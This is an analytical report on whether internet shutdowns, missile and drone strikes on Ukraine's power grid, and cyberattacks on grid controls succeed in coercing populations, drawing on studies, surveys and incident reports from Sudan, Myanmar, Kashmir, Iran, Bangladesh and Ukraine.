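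*Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, 2020) examines daily records of demonstrations and riots in Africa before, during and after shutdowns between January 2017 and May 2019. It concentrates on countries where people were already protesting. It found no strong or immediately clear effect in either direction. When a shutdown followed a run of protests, the protests usually continued or increased sharply. In Ethiopia, for example, the two days with the most simultaneous peaceful demonstrations were 29 November 2017, before a social media shutdown, and 19 December, in the middle of it. The study illustrates patterns and does not try to estimate a causal effect.

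Its longest example is Sudan, where the government disrupted social media for 68 days from December 2018, during protests against President Omar al-Bashir. Facebook's share of social media page views fell from 56% to under 10%. Sudan's share of the world's Google searches dropped to about half its usual level, although some of that drop may have come from people using VPNs that made them appear to be abroad. The protests continued and became increasingly concentrated in the capital. The Sudanese Professionals Association, an alliance of 17 unions, coordinated some of the protests. In April 2019, some weeks after social media returned, the army removed Bashir.

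Movements with an organisation behind them seem to cope best with shutdowns. Indian farmers kept up a protest from September 2020 to November 2021 despite shutdowns and other pressure, until the government repealed the three laws they opposed (Madapathi 2024, *Digital Barricades and Blackouts*). During student protests in Delhi in 2026, technologists helped students set up ways to communicate without the mobile networks, according to Open's *CJP Protests*. Tech Policy Press reports that the police there used automated biometric surveillance as well as mobile suspensions and signal jammers.

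### Why the numbers are hard to interpret

Governments shut networks when they already expect trouble. The journalist Uzair Rizvi told Poynter (2019) that shutdowns in India come when the government "fears or anticipates violence". Suppose a district normally has two riots a week and officials learn that a funeral is likely to set off ten. They cut the internet, and there are six riots. The shutdown has prevented four, but a researcher who compares weeks with and without shutdowns will find three times as many riots in the shutdown week and may conclude that the shutdown backfired.

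There is good evidence of this kind of selection. *Strategic disruptions* (Miner 2025) found that Indian shutdowns mostly happen in areas with less support for the ruling party, after opposition violence and before the military steps up its own violence. The riots that follow a shutdown could therefore be a response to soldiers, or part of a conflict that was already growing.

The bias can also make shutdowns look more effective than they are. If officials wait until unrest peaks before cutting the internet, it would probably have declined without the shutdown. And most counts of protests rely heavily on news reports, which are harder to file from a place with no internet, so recorded protests may fall partly because fewer are reported.

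None of this rules out a backfire, but India's fourfold increase in violence should not be read as the effect of switching off phones. These studies also don't include a group of uprisings that faced a shutdown but no police. Rydzak came closest by separating out shutdowns that coincided with state violence, and found more peaceful protest in those cases. But police may have been present even where no state violence was recorded.

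### Myanmar: fewer demonstrations, as much violence

*Technology of liberation or control?*, by the economist Alexander Fertig, avoids part of the selection problem. In March 2021, six weeks after Myanmar's coup, the military cut mobile data nationwide, including in places where it had no particular reason to expect protests. The cut mattered most where many people had been online, so Fertig mapped mobile coverage in each township and combined the map with 17 million Facebook posts and records of protests and violence.

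Daily Facebook posts fell by more than half and protests by about 25%. For every additional 10,000 people with coverage in a township, protests fell by a further 8–9% in the following weeks. Armed clashes and attacks on civilians did not change in the same way. This is the best evidence that a shutdown can suppress peaceful protest, and it suggests that shutdowns do little to reduce violence.

Military violence may explain some of the fall in protest, because the townships with the best coverage were mostly urban and the military was using more force in the cities at the same time. On 14 March, the day before the nationwide cut, soldiers and police killed dozens of people in Hlaing Tharyar, an industrial suburb of Yangon, and the shooting surely kept some people there at home. Attacks on civilians showed no matching change, which counts against this explanation, but people can stay afraid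 without new attacks.

The forces in Myanmar's cities were large and visible. Police handled the first demonstrations with water cannon, rubber bullets and some live rounds. The generals then sent in light infantry divisions, combat units that had long fought ethnic minorities. While the internet was off each night, police and soldiers went from house to house arresting organisers, as well as officials and doctors who were on strike. Neighbours could not post warnings. On 27 March troops killed more than 100 people around the country. On 9 April, a week after the military also cut wireless broadband, soldiers attacked barricades in the city of Bago with heavy weapons and killed about 80 people.

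The shutdown made it harder for people to gather or warn each other, and it slowed news from places like Bago. It did not make them accept the coup. Many left the cities, joined armed groups and took large parts of the country from the military over the next three years. Fertig found that later shutdowns had no significant effect on demonstrations. He attributes this to surveillance, arrests and self-censorship, which had made the internet less useful for organising. There were also far fewer street protests left to prevent.

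The longer record is consistent with Gohdes's work on Syria. *Technology of Liberation or Control?*, Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the same research, links internet access to more political violence in the long run and to more military control. A military that can monitor people online may have good reason to leave them connected.

### Kashmir: a curfew with the phones off

In August 2019 the Indian government sent tens of thousands of extra paramilitary police to Kashmir, which already had one of the heaviest security presences in the world. They set up barricades and razor wire in Srinagar, the largest city, and kept people off the streets. Many Kashmiris therefore could not have reached a demonstration even if they had known about one. The authorities also confined most of the region's political leaders, including three former chief ministers. In November the government told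 parliament that it had detained 5,161 people since 4 August.

On 9 August thousands of people protested in Soura, a neighbourhood of Srinagar, and clashed with security forces, who fired tear gas and pellets. Residents then dug trenches and blocked the roads to keep the police out. Across Kashmir, protests and riots grew for four days after the blackout began, Rydzak told HuffPost India, but no larger uprising followed.

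An earlier shutdown gives some idea of what the troops contributed. According to Cheddar, the government shut down internet and mobile networks for 133 days after security forces killed the militant leader Burhan Wani in 2016, and nearly 100 people died in the unrest. There was no unrest on that scale in 2019. The comparison is rough, since the 2019 blackout was more complete and no popular figure had been killed to set off riots. But in 2019 the extra forces and the arrests came first, while in 2016 the government was reacting to crowds.

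Because of the blackout, people in one part of Srinagar did not know what was happening in another, and families went weeks without news of detained relatives. The blackout also let the government deny events for a few days. The home ministry called the first reports of a mass protest in Soura fabricated, and acknowledged the clashes only after foreign broadcasters had shown film of them.

### Iran: two nights in January

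Iran's local outages of late December 2025 and early January 2026 did not stop the protests from spreading. The largest crowds came out on the evening of 8 January, as the country was going offline, and again on 9 January, when almost nobody had a connection. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, had already called for people to gather at 8 p.m. on both nights, so those who knew the time could go to the nearest main street without a phone.

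The Revolutionary Guards, their Basij militia and the regular police fired on these crowds with rifles and shotguns from the streets and rooftops. The government later acknowledged just over 3,000 deaths, including members of the security forces, and rights groups put the total far higher. Patrols and mass arrests followed. Because the blackout and the killings began within hours of each other, no statistical method can separate their effects on the protests. But the crowds of 9 January suggest that the blackout alone would not have ended the protests.

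The shutdown was more useful for hiding what the security forces were doing. For several days the outside world depended on phone calls from border areas and on a small number of Starlink users, who sent out footage of rows of bodies at a morgue south of Tehran. Relatives in one city could not find out whether the same thing was happening in the next. Iran had imposed a similar shutdown in November 2019, when observers at first greatly undercounted the dead, as Good Authority reported. Good Authority also argues that a shutdown damages the documentation of violence long after service returns.

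This seems to contradict Gohdes's result for Syria, but the situations differed. In Syria, a network of groups was counting the dead in a war that had lasted months or years, and they could add names after the connection came back. In Iran, most of the killing took place in two days.

A government that can hide killings may also be more willing to kill. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2026) models a government that decides whether to repress activists and whether to conceal it, and a public that sees only part of this and decides whether to protest. When concealment becomes easier, the government hides more of its repression and has more reason to repress. Total repression can then rise while visible repression falls, making the government look more tolerant. A shutdown is an obvious way to make concealment easier, though the model is not specifically about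 internet shutdowns.

### Bangladesh, Nepal and Afghanistan

Bangladesh's government fell even though it had shut down the internet and had many armed men on the streets. In July 2024 students protested against job quotas that favoured the families of independence-war veterans. Police and supporters of the ruling party attacked them, and on 18 July the government cut off internet access in almost the whole country. The next night it declared a curfew, deployed the army and authorised troops to shoot on sight.

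The blackout worked at first. Interviews in *Internet blackouts and digital authoritarianism* (2025) describe how it stalled coordination and hid the repression. Broadband started to come back on 23 July and mobile data on 28 July. People then saw videos of what had happened while they were offline, and the protests grew into a campaign to remove the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. On 5 August, with huge crowds marching on the capital and the army unwilling to shoot them, she fled to India. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them killed by the security forces.

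The shutdown in Bangladesh delayed the public's reaction to the killings but did not prevent it. A longer shutdown might have delayed it further, but the country's large garment industry could not deal with foreign buyers while offline, and the government was under pressure to reconnect.

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government tried a milder measure, ordering a block on 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube, because they had not registered with the authorities. The ban gave people who disagreed about many things a shared grievance. The rest of the internet stayed up, and young people who were already angry about corruption organised on TikTok, which had registered, and on the chat service Discord. On 8 September police shot at a crowd outside parliament in Kathmandu, and 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban the same night. The next day protesters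 set fire to parliament and other government buildings, the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned, and soldiers took over security in the city.

The Taliban's internet shutdown failed without any uprising. In September 2025 they began cutting fibre-optic internet in several Afghan provinces, saying this would prevent immorality. On 29 September they extended the cut to the whole country. Mobile phones depended on the same fibre lines, so most calls stopped too. Airlines cancelled flights from Kabul, banks could not make transfers, and aid agencies lost touch with their staff.

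The Taliban's own ministries and provincial offices also ran on phones and messaging apps. Officials in Kabul could not easily reach governors, border posts or police commanders, and service returned after about 48 hours. The Taliban were in little danger of losing control, since they had armed men in every district and faced no serious resistance, but they could not run the country that way. Iran avoided this problem during its wartime shutdown by keeping up a domestic network that had taken years to build.

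Some governments have backed down with much less trouble at home. Schneier and Rosson (2025) write in *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* that international condemnation has worked in some cases, such as Mauritius and South Sudan.

### Punishment, incapacitation or cover

Shutdowns have a poor record as punishment, partly because governments have seldom used them that way. A shutdown meant as punishment would have to come with a demand that people could meet. The nearest example is probably Cameroon, which cut off the internet in its English-speaking regions for 93 days in 2017 while teachers and lawyers there were on strike. The strikes outlasted the shutdown, and by the end of the year separatists were fighting the army.

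Internet shutdowns have had some success in reducing people's ability to organise protests. Myanmar in March 2021 and the first days of Bangladesh's blackout suggest that a sudden cut can disrupt peaceful protest for days or weeks. Shutdowns work less well against riots, which need little planning, or against unions and neighbourhoods that can organise in person. They did not stop crowds in Cairo or Tehran that already knew when to come out.

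Internet shutdowns have been used most consistently to support ground forces. In Syria, the army seems to have used them to weaken armed opponents during attacks. In Myanmar they made night arrests easier, and in Iran they hid a massacre while it was happening. All of these uses depend on someone going into the streets to shoot or arrest people.

That leaves a government dependent on whether its soldiers obey. Iran's security forces fired on the crowds, and the government survived. The armies of Egypt, Sudan and Bangladesh eventually refused to protect their rulers, and internet shutdowns could not make up for the loss of military support.

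## Missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Russia has no soldiers in Kyiv or Odesa, but since October 2022 it has repeatedly cut off their electricity from hundreds of kilometres away. Ukraine is therefore the largest modern test of whether cutting off services can coerce people whom the attacker's ground forces cannot reach. The test is imperfect because Russia also has a large army fighting in the east and south of the country, and Ukrainians are responding to the ground war as well as the power cuts.

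### From substations to power plants

Russia hit power plants near Kharkiv on 11 September 2022 and began a nationwide campaign against the grid on 10 October. That winter it concentrated on the high-voltage substations that connect the grid, although it also hit power plants. Even an undamaged power plant is of little use if the substation next to it cannot carry its output. Russian military hackers had caused much smaller blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and tried again in 2022.

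According to DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, a strike on 15 November left around 10 million customers without electricity. Eight days later, another strike set off the cascade mentioned earlier, the only nationwide one of the war. The drop in frequency forced all of Ukraine's working nuclear plants into an emergency shutdown, which Lapatina says had never happened before. The strikes eased in March 2023, and Russia did not mount another campaign on this scale for a year.

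From March to August 2024, Russia targeted the power plants themselves. UN human rights monitors counted nine waves of attacks (Global Rift, *The War on the Grid*, 2026). They reported that Ukraine had lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what it needs in winter. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. By June, 73% of the country's thermal units, which burn coal or gas, were out of operation, and some cities had no power for 12 hours or more a day in midsummer.

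In the winter of 2024–25 Russia added gas production to its targets. Most Ukrainian cities have district heating, in which a central plant burns gas to heat water and pumps the water to radiators in apartment blocks, so a gas shortage leaves homes cold. A fourth campaign, which began in July 2025, also targeted gas. *Racing against the next winter*, by the Warsaw think tank OSW, reports that strikes in early October temporarily cut gas output by 40–60%. Production for 2025 as a whole, however, fell by only about 7%, and Ukraine imported more gas to make up the difference.

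From late October 2025, Russia again targeted electricity and heating, with new tactics. Lapatina describes an attempt to split the grid in two by destroying power plants in the east and the lines that bring power from the west. Russia also struck substations that connect nuclear plants to the grid. These plants produce more than half of Ukraine's electricity. Russia has avoided hitting the reactors directly, but losing a substation can force a reactor to shut down, because it needs the grid to carry away its output and run its cooling pumps. DiXi counted at least seven attacks in this campaign after which reactors had to reduce output or stop.

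### The winter of 2025–26

In January 2026 Russia launched four massive attacks aimed mainly at Kyiv, hitting the substations around the city and the large plants that supply both its electricity and its heat. The government declared an emergency in the electricity sector on 16 January. DiXi quotes two official comparisons of supply and demand:

- On 15 January, Ukraine needed about 18 GW and could supply only about 11 GW.
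- On 12 February, the forecast peak was 16.4 GW, against 12.3 GW from domestic power plants and imports together.

The January shortfall was 39% of demand, equivalent to a little over nine hours a day without power for everyone if shared equally. The cuts were uneven because operators kept hospitals and waterworks running where they could, and damaged substations limited how much power could reach some cities. Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light* reports that some districts of Kyiv and the surrounding region received electricity for only two to six hours a day, and others had none for several days. OSW mentions outages of more than 24 hours. Central and western Ukraine were less severely affected than Kyiv, Odesa and the cities east of the Dnieper.

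The loss of heat was worse than the loss of light. On several occasions, about 6,000 of Kyiv's 11,000 apartment blocks had no heating for days, which affected an estimated 2 million people. The temperature in many flats fell to 12°C. In Troieshchyna, a district of nearly 300,000 people, the heating was off from mid-January to mid-February, while temperatures outside fell as low as −15°C. In early February Russia destroyed the Darnytska heat and power plant, which left around 1,100 blocks with no heat source to reconnect to.

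Heating failures also damaged buildings. When hot water stopped circulating in a hard frost, workers had to drain the pipes before they froze, and old pipes often burst when refilled, flooding whole columns of flats. Without electricity, pumps could not maintain the water supply, and Kyiv's trams and trolleybuses stopped. Amnesty International's *Mine is half-trouble only… I can ignite the gas, heat a brick* quotes a Kyiv resident who called the situation "harsh survival mode".

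By the second week of March, Kyiv had gone a week without outages. The national power deficit had fallen from 5–6 GW to about 1 GW, partly because of repairs and partly because of warmer weather.

### The strikes of autumn 2026

The attacks intensified again in September 2026. On the night of 13 October, Russia badly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky. The grid operator, Ukrenergo, brought back rolling blackouts. On 3 November, Russia fired 289 drones, 59 cruise missiles and 17 ballistic missiles. *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* (Culverwell, 2026) describes this as the largest attack on the energy system that year. The attack stopped three power plants belonging to DTEK, Ukraine's biggest private energy company. Russia aimed three of the drones at a substation that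 the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant depends on.

By late November the strikes were mostly hitting substations that route power between regions. ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026) describes an elderly woman in Kyiv who has electricity for a few hours a day and loses heat, gas and water whenever the power goes out. On 2 December all of Chernihiv was without power, and Kyiv's trams and trolleybuses stopped again. The Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026) counted more than 40 strikes on energy sites in the first three days of December. On 5 December, Ukrinform reported a mass attack on gas facilities in three regions.

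Russia has also been hitting the people who repair the grid. In early November a drone struck a vehicle carrying engineers in the Sumy region and injured three of them. On 2 December an attack killed three energy workers in Kyiv, h.ua reports. The energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, accuses Russia of deliberately striking repair crews (Vivdych 2026, *Fix it, get hit again*). Russia has struggled to keep the power off mainly because Ukraine repairs the damage, and killing engineers is one way to slow those repairs.

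### How much capacity Ukraine lost

Published figures for the damage seem to contradict each other, mainly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38 GW | Generating capacity before February 2022 | Lapatina |
| About two-thirds of that | Capacity that Russia has occupied, damaged or destroyed since then | DiXi Group |
| About 9 GW | Losses in the 2024 campaign | UN monitors, in Global Rift |
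| About 18 GW | Capacity left in autumn 2025 | Lapatina |
| About 9 GW | Capacity damaged or destroyed in the winter of 2025–26 | OSW |
| 97% | Share of the damage that crews had repaired or were repairing by March 2026 | DTEK, in Kyiv Post |

Adding the two 9 GW losses, which are from different years, would count some units twice, because crews had repaired part of the 2024 damage before Russia struck again. The 18 GW left in autumn 2025 already excludes the damage they had not repaired, so subtracting that winter's 9 GW loss leaves about 9 GW. Imports averaged nearly 2 GW in February, so Ukraine's own plants accounted for a little over 10 GW of the 12.3 GW available on 12 February. These figures are reasonably consistent if crews had restored a small part of the damaged capacity by then.

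DTEK's 97% figure is compatible with heavy losses because it includes repairs that had only begun. It also covers power lines as well as power plants, and crews can restring a line much faster than they can rebuild a turbine hall. Shmyhal's plan for the following winter was to repair or rebuild 4 GW of generating capacity and add 1.5 GW in small plants. Even if the plan had fully succeeded, Ukraine would not have replaced all the capacity it had lost.

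Counts of attacks also depend on what each source includes. DiXi lists 64 massive attacks between 2022 and early 2026, while the energy ministry counts nearly 6,000 because it includes the local strikes that happen almost every day near the front. In autumn 2026, officials reported more than 350 attacks by 30 October (Shakhova, 2026, *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September*) and more than 1,000 strikes three weeks later. Attacks had become more frequent, but what officials counted may also have changed. *Russia launches 128 attacks on Ukraine's energy grid in a single week* (Myrnyi, 2026) gives 128 attacks and 219 cases of damage for one week in early November.

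Ukraine permanently lost about 350 of the 800 pieces of equipment damaged by the end of October, the news site ForUA (2026) reports. Crews restored power to nearly 15 million customers in November, but that total probably counts many households several times, once for each outage.

### What kept the grid running

Ukrenergo's first defence was to cut power to customers deliberately, before a shortage could cause cascading failures. These blackouts began as an emergency measure but became routine. Published schedules told people when to expect power, so they could plan when to charge batteries and cook.

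Ukraine also relied heavily on repairs to keep the power on. DTEK alone had up to 4,000 people working on them. Crews took parts from other power plants and searched Europe for spare transformers and turbines. A drone carries too little explosive to destroy a large facility, and OSW reports that crews can usually repair the damage within about half a day. Ballistic missiles do much more harm, and Ukraine can intercept them only with the PAC-3 missiles of the American Patriot system.

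Ukraine had received about 650 of these interceptors since 2022. In the first two weeks of the war in Iran in March 2026, the countries fighting there used more than the 620 that manufacturers can make in a year. OSW warned that the shortage could cause Ukraine to lose key power plants the next winter.

Ukraine has also put barriers of sand, metal and concrete around its transformers. By late October 2026, 235 of them had what officials call second-level protection. Shmyhal told parliament that only one ballistic missile had hit a protected site, though he did not say how many had been aimed at such sites. The building programme was at the centre of the biggest corruption scandal of Zelensky's presidency.

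Imports became important after Ukraine connected its grid to the European one in spring 2022. Monthly imports rose from 415,000 megawatt-hours in November 2025 to 1.26 million in February 2026, and imports covered about a fifth of consumption that winter. But this reliance gave Ukraine's neighbours leverage over it. In February, Hungary supplied nearly half of the imports. That month, Hungary and Slovakia threatened to stop selling power to Ukraine unless Russian oil flowed again through a pipeline that crosses the country. Neither restricted its power exports, although Slovakia ended an agreement on emergency supplies.

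Small power sources filled some of the remaining gap. Companies built more than a gigawatt of small gas-fired plants, and more than 5,000 solar and other small installations joined the grid in 2025. Six battery parks could supply about 600,000 homes for two hours, giving operators time to react after a strike. Households and shops ran generators, and fuel imports rose to nearly a million tonnes a month in December and January. Local authorities opened heated public rooms with electricity, known as Points of Invincibility. More than 400 were operating in five districts of the Dnipropetrovsk region on one day in November 2026.

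### What Russia demanded

Russia has seldom tied a demand directly to the blackouts. It usually describes its targets as sites that supply the Ukrainian arms industry, which would make the strikes an attempt to incapacitate Ukraine rather than coerce it. One clear exception came the day after the November 2022 blackout, when Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Ukraine's leaders could end their people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands. Kyiv Post reports that Russian television openly defended the attacks as a way to make civilians suffer as much as possible.

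Russia's demands for ending the war as a whole have been large and fairly constant. In June 2024 President Vladimir Putin called on Ukraine to withdraw from the four regions Russia claims to have annexed (Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson) and to give up joining NATO. In December 2025 Russia rejected a Christmas ceasefire and repeated that a settlement must deal with what it calls the war's root causes, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 22, 2025* (2025) from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington. In May 2026, after the hardest winter of the war, Peskov was still demanding that Ukraine withdraw from the four regions, Euromaidan Press (2026) reported.

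Both of Schelling's conditions for coercion were weak here. Ukrainians knew only roughly what Russia wanted, and they had little reason to think that conceding would end the harm. In a January 2026 survey, 57% of respondents were sure that Russia would attack again after a freeze in the fighting, even if Ukraine had security guarantees. The United States had brokered a limited truce on energy strikes in March 2025, but Lapatina writes that Russia did not keep to it. Conceding also could not have restored heating to the blocks that the Darnytska plant had served, because the plant no longer existed.

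### Opinion before and after each winter

The best data come from the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), which has asked about territorial concessions since May 2022. Respondents choose between saying that Ukraine may give up some territory to achieve peace as soon as possible and keep its independence, and saying that it should not do so under any circumstances, even if the war lasts longer and threatens its independence (KIIS's *Readiness of the Ukrainian population for territorial concessions*). The results below appeared in Odessa Journal, Ukrinform's *Over half of Ukrainians stand firm against any territorial concessions*, Interfax-Ukraine's *Most Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions in war with Russia* and Censor.NET's *53% of Ukrainians oppose territorial concessions*.

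| Survey | Would accept some losses | Against any concession |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2022 to May 2023 | 8–10% | 82–87% |
| May 2024 | 32% | 55% |
| February 2025 | 39% | 50% |
| May–June 2025 | 38% | 52% |
| Autumn 2025 | 38% | 54% |
| December 2025 | 33% | 53% |

The first winter of strikes had no visible effect on these answers. The share willing to concede roughly tripled in the following year, but Russia resumed its grid campaign only in the last two months of that period. The failure of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive and the delay in American aid are more likely explanations. By February 2025, after two more campaigns, the share had risen another seven percentage points, and the strikes may have contributed. It was no higher at the end of 2025.

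In late January 2026, at the worst point of the next winter, KIIS asked about a more specific bargain, in which Ukraine would give up the rest of Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions) in return for security guarantees. Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026) reports that 59% of people in Kyiv rejected the bargain, compared with 52% nationally. The Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena reported that the national share had risen to 60% by August.

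KIIS has also asked directly about the strikes. In October 2022, 86% wanted to keep fighting even if the shelling continued, and 10% wanted talks to stop it as soon as possible, even with concessions. *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts to leave Ukrainians without* (Grushetskyi, 2026) reports a survey from August and September 2026 in which 77% wanted to keep resisting even if people had to go without electricity, heating and sewage services for a time, and 12% would accept any Russian demand. Resolve may have fallen more than these figures suggest, because the alternative offered to respondents in 2026 amounted to surrender, while in 2022 it was only negotiation.

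In late October 2026, with large-scale outages already under way, 76% of respondents still chose resistance (Grushetskyi (2026), in *Russian strikes on Ukraine, Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries*). In the east, the region closest to the heaviest fighting, the share had dropped from 68% to 58% in about six weeks. The drop is within the margin of error for such a small group, but it is the result most likely to worry the government.

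In a third question, KIIS asks people how much longer they are ready to endure the war. The share answering "as long as necessary" was 57% in the first half of 2025 and 60% in the second. In January 2026, when much of Kyiv had no heating, it was 65% nationally and 72% in the capital, according to Re: Russia's *Between The Inevitable and The Unreliable*.

By April, when most homes had power again, the share had fallen to 61% in Kyiv and 49% in the west. The blackouts were probably not the main cause, since the share fell 17 points in the west, where outages had been milder, and only 11 in Kyiv, though delayed exhaustion from the winter could have played a part. By late October, after months of ballistic missile strikes on Kyiv, the share there had risen to 76%. These regional figures are rough, since the October survey covered only 828 people nationwide and probably fewer than 100 in Kyiv.

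Other answers show more strain. The share of Ukrainians fully confident of victory fell from 60% to 47% between July and September 2026 (NV, *79% expect Ukraine to win, but confidence declines*, 2026). In December 2025, 54% named Russian strikes as the main cause of the outages, and 31% named the Ukrainian authorities' failure to prepare. Anger at the authorities does not seem to have become a wish to give in, and trust in Zelensky stayed at about 61% through January.

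One known weakness of wartime polls is that some people give the patriotic answer they think others expect. When KIIS asked respondents about an acquaintance's opinion instead of their own, trust in Zelensky fell from 61% to 53%, although the answers on Donbas hardly changed. Another is that wording affects the answers. bne IntelliNews' *Majority of Ukrainians back peace deal with territorial concessions if framed positively* describes a survey in which support for a proposed deal depended heavily on how it was worded.

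The surveys also leave out people who have gone abroad. This makes coercion harder to measure, because those least able to bear another winter may leave, making the remaining population look more determined. Blackouts may be more effective at driving people out of a city than at forcing it to comply. Culverwell reports that many residents left Kyiv in autumn 2026.

### Ukraine's bargaining position and the ground war

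Ukraine's official position on peace terms has changed considerably since 2022. In the first winter of strikes, Zelensky's peace plan required Russia to withdraw from all Ukrainian territory, including Crimea. By December 2025 his government was negotiating over a 20-point American-backed plan and wanted a ceasefire before any final agreement (OSW, *Dispute over peace*, 2025). That month Zelensky offered to concede one of Russia's main demands by giving up Ukraine's bid to join NATO in return for security guarantees, Proto Thema reported.

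American pressure explains the timing of these changes better than the blackouts do. In early March 2025 the United States suspended arms deliveries and intelligence sharing. About a week later, Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed both. It was pressing an ally that depended on its supplies, much as Truman had done with France over the Aosta Valley. The NATO offer also came while the United States was pressing Ukraine for a quick settlement.

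American pressure on Ukraine has not always worked. In autumn 2026 the United States eased sanctions on Russia, cut back intelligence for Ukraine and demanded an end to Ukrainian strikes on Russian oil refineries. *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the share of Ukrainians ready to endure the war rose to 62%. In KIIS's late October survey, 80% wanted the refinery strikes to continue even if American support ended.

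The clearest test of the grid campaign came on 4 and 5 February 2026, when negotiators met in Abu Dhabi during the heating crisis. Russia wanted Ukrainian troops to leave the part of the Donetsk region they still held, and Ukraine's government had its strongest reason that week to give up territory in order to restore heating in Kyiv. UIAMP's *The situation in Ukraine. January 28* (2026) describes several indirect Ukrainian concessions but no real willingness to accept Russia's terms.

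The effects of the ground war are harder to separate from those of the blackouts. In Abu Dhabi, Russia wanted Ukraine to hand over land that the Russian army was trying to capture. In its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 27, 2026* (2026), ISW expected that the army could not take the rest of Donetsk before August 2027, even at its faster pace of late 2025. OSW (2026) put total Russian losses at 1.2 million killed and wounded. Because the front was moving so slowly, Ukraine's leaders could reasonably expect to keep this land for at least another year. If the army had been advancing faster, the same blackouts might have put much more pressure on them to give it up.

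The strikes also supported the ground war directly, because Ukraine used Patriot interceptors to defend power plants rather than other targets and bought transformers with money that could have gone to weapons. DiXi cites about 12 billion hryvnias (around $270 million) in lost taxes in January 2026 alone. The central bank expected the electricity shortage to reduce economic growth that year by 0.4%. Oleksandr Danylyuk of the British defence institute RUSI told ABC News that Russia's aim was "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization". The campaign has partly achieved that aim, but it has not stopped the Ukrainian army, which runs mainly on diesel.

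### What the campaign cost Russia

DiXi estimates that Russia used about 12,700 drones and 2,900 missiles in its massive attacks on the energy system up to early 2026. It launched more than 80% of them after the start of 2025. Russia does not publish the weapons' prices, and outside estimates vary widely. At $35,000–80,000 per drone and $1–2 million per missile, they cost between $3.3 billion and $6.8 billion in total. At the same prices, the attack of 3 November 2026 cost roughly $90–175 million.

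These totals are probably too low because they leave out near-daily local strikes and the aircraft, fuel and wages needed to launch the weapons. Counts of the weapons also differ. OSW reports that 7,000 drones targeted Ukrenergo's facilities in the first eight weeks of 2026, while Kyiv Post reports just over 5,000 in attacks on the energy system during the whole winter.

Russia turned off Kyiv's heating without needing anyone in the city, but the attacks required a great many people elsewhere. If the weapons cost $5 billion and half of that paid for labour at $20,000 per worker per year, making them would have taken 125,000 years of work, or about 37,000 full-time workers for the nearly three and a half years that DiXi's count covers. These assumptions are crude, and the true number could easily be half or double that. The estimate also excludes the bomber crews, sailors, launch teams and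 intelligence staff who chose the targets and fired the weapons.

The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian officials over the strikes. The first warrants, issued on 5 March 2024, named Sergei Kobylash, the commander of Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded its Black Sea Fleet. On 25 June the court added Sergei Shoigu, who had been defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. It accuses all four of two war crimes, directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive harm to civilians, and of inhumane acts as a crime against humanity.

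The International Criminal Court's arrest warrants cover strikes on power plants and substations from October 2022 to March 2023. A UN commission of inquiry has since accused Russia of crimes against humanity over its attacks on energy sites. Russia does not recognise the court's authority. Its later campaigns have been much heavier than the one the warrants cover.

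## Cyberattacks on power and water controls, and what AI adds

To keep cutting power to Ukrainian cities, Russia needed thousands of missiles and drones and a large workforce to make them. Breaking into an operator's computers takes far fewer people, and they can work from another country. But intrusions have caused very few blackouts, and the longest well-documented one ended within six hours.

The table compares the main cases. The 2015 and 2016 figures come from *The Subversive Trilemma*, for which the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer interviewed 23 people in Ukraine and studied forensic reports and leaked documents. The Polish figures come from the *Energy Sector Incident Report* and the *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, both by CERT Polska, the national cyber-response team.

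| Case | Preparation | Who lost service | Length | How service returned | Other force used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people | 6 hours | Staff switched to manual control | None linked to it |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | 31 months, including the first 19 | Part of the city and its surroundings | 75 minutes | Staff switched to manual control | None linked to it |
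| Ukraine, April 2022 | Over a month | Nobody, according to officials | None | Defenders stopped the attack | Full-scale invasion |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | About four months | Not published | Not published | Not published | Mass missile strikes the same day |
| Poland, December 2025 | 11 days inside one plant, perhaps nine months inside another | No customers | None for customers | Plant staff restored the controls | None |
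| Caracas, January 2026 | Unknown | Parts of the city | Under two hours at several substations | Unknown | Special forces and 150 aircraft |

### Ukraine: two blackouts and two wartime attacks

In 2014 the intruders spent about five months reaching the computers that controlled Ukrainian substations, then another 14 months learning how to use them. On 23 December 2015 they disconnected about 30 substations belonging to three power companies, and later deleted data to slow the recovery. The outage affected less than 1% of Ukraine's population and about 0.015% of the day's electricity consumption. Only a few Ukrainian news outlets covered it, none on the front page. All three companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier, but none had reported it or acted on it.

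A year later the same group attacked a substation near Kyiv shortly before midnight. This time it also tried to cause lasting damage to the equipment, but a mistake made that part of the attack fail. The outage was shorter than in 2015 and most people were asleep. Maschmeyer considers the effect smaller, though on his figures the attack may have cut off more electricity, up to about 250 megawatt-hours compared with roughly 60 in 2015.

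These two cases are the most firmly established. Forensic reports and the power companies' statements support them, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over attacks that included both. Security researchers call their group Sandworm.

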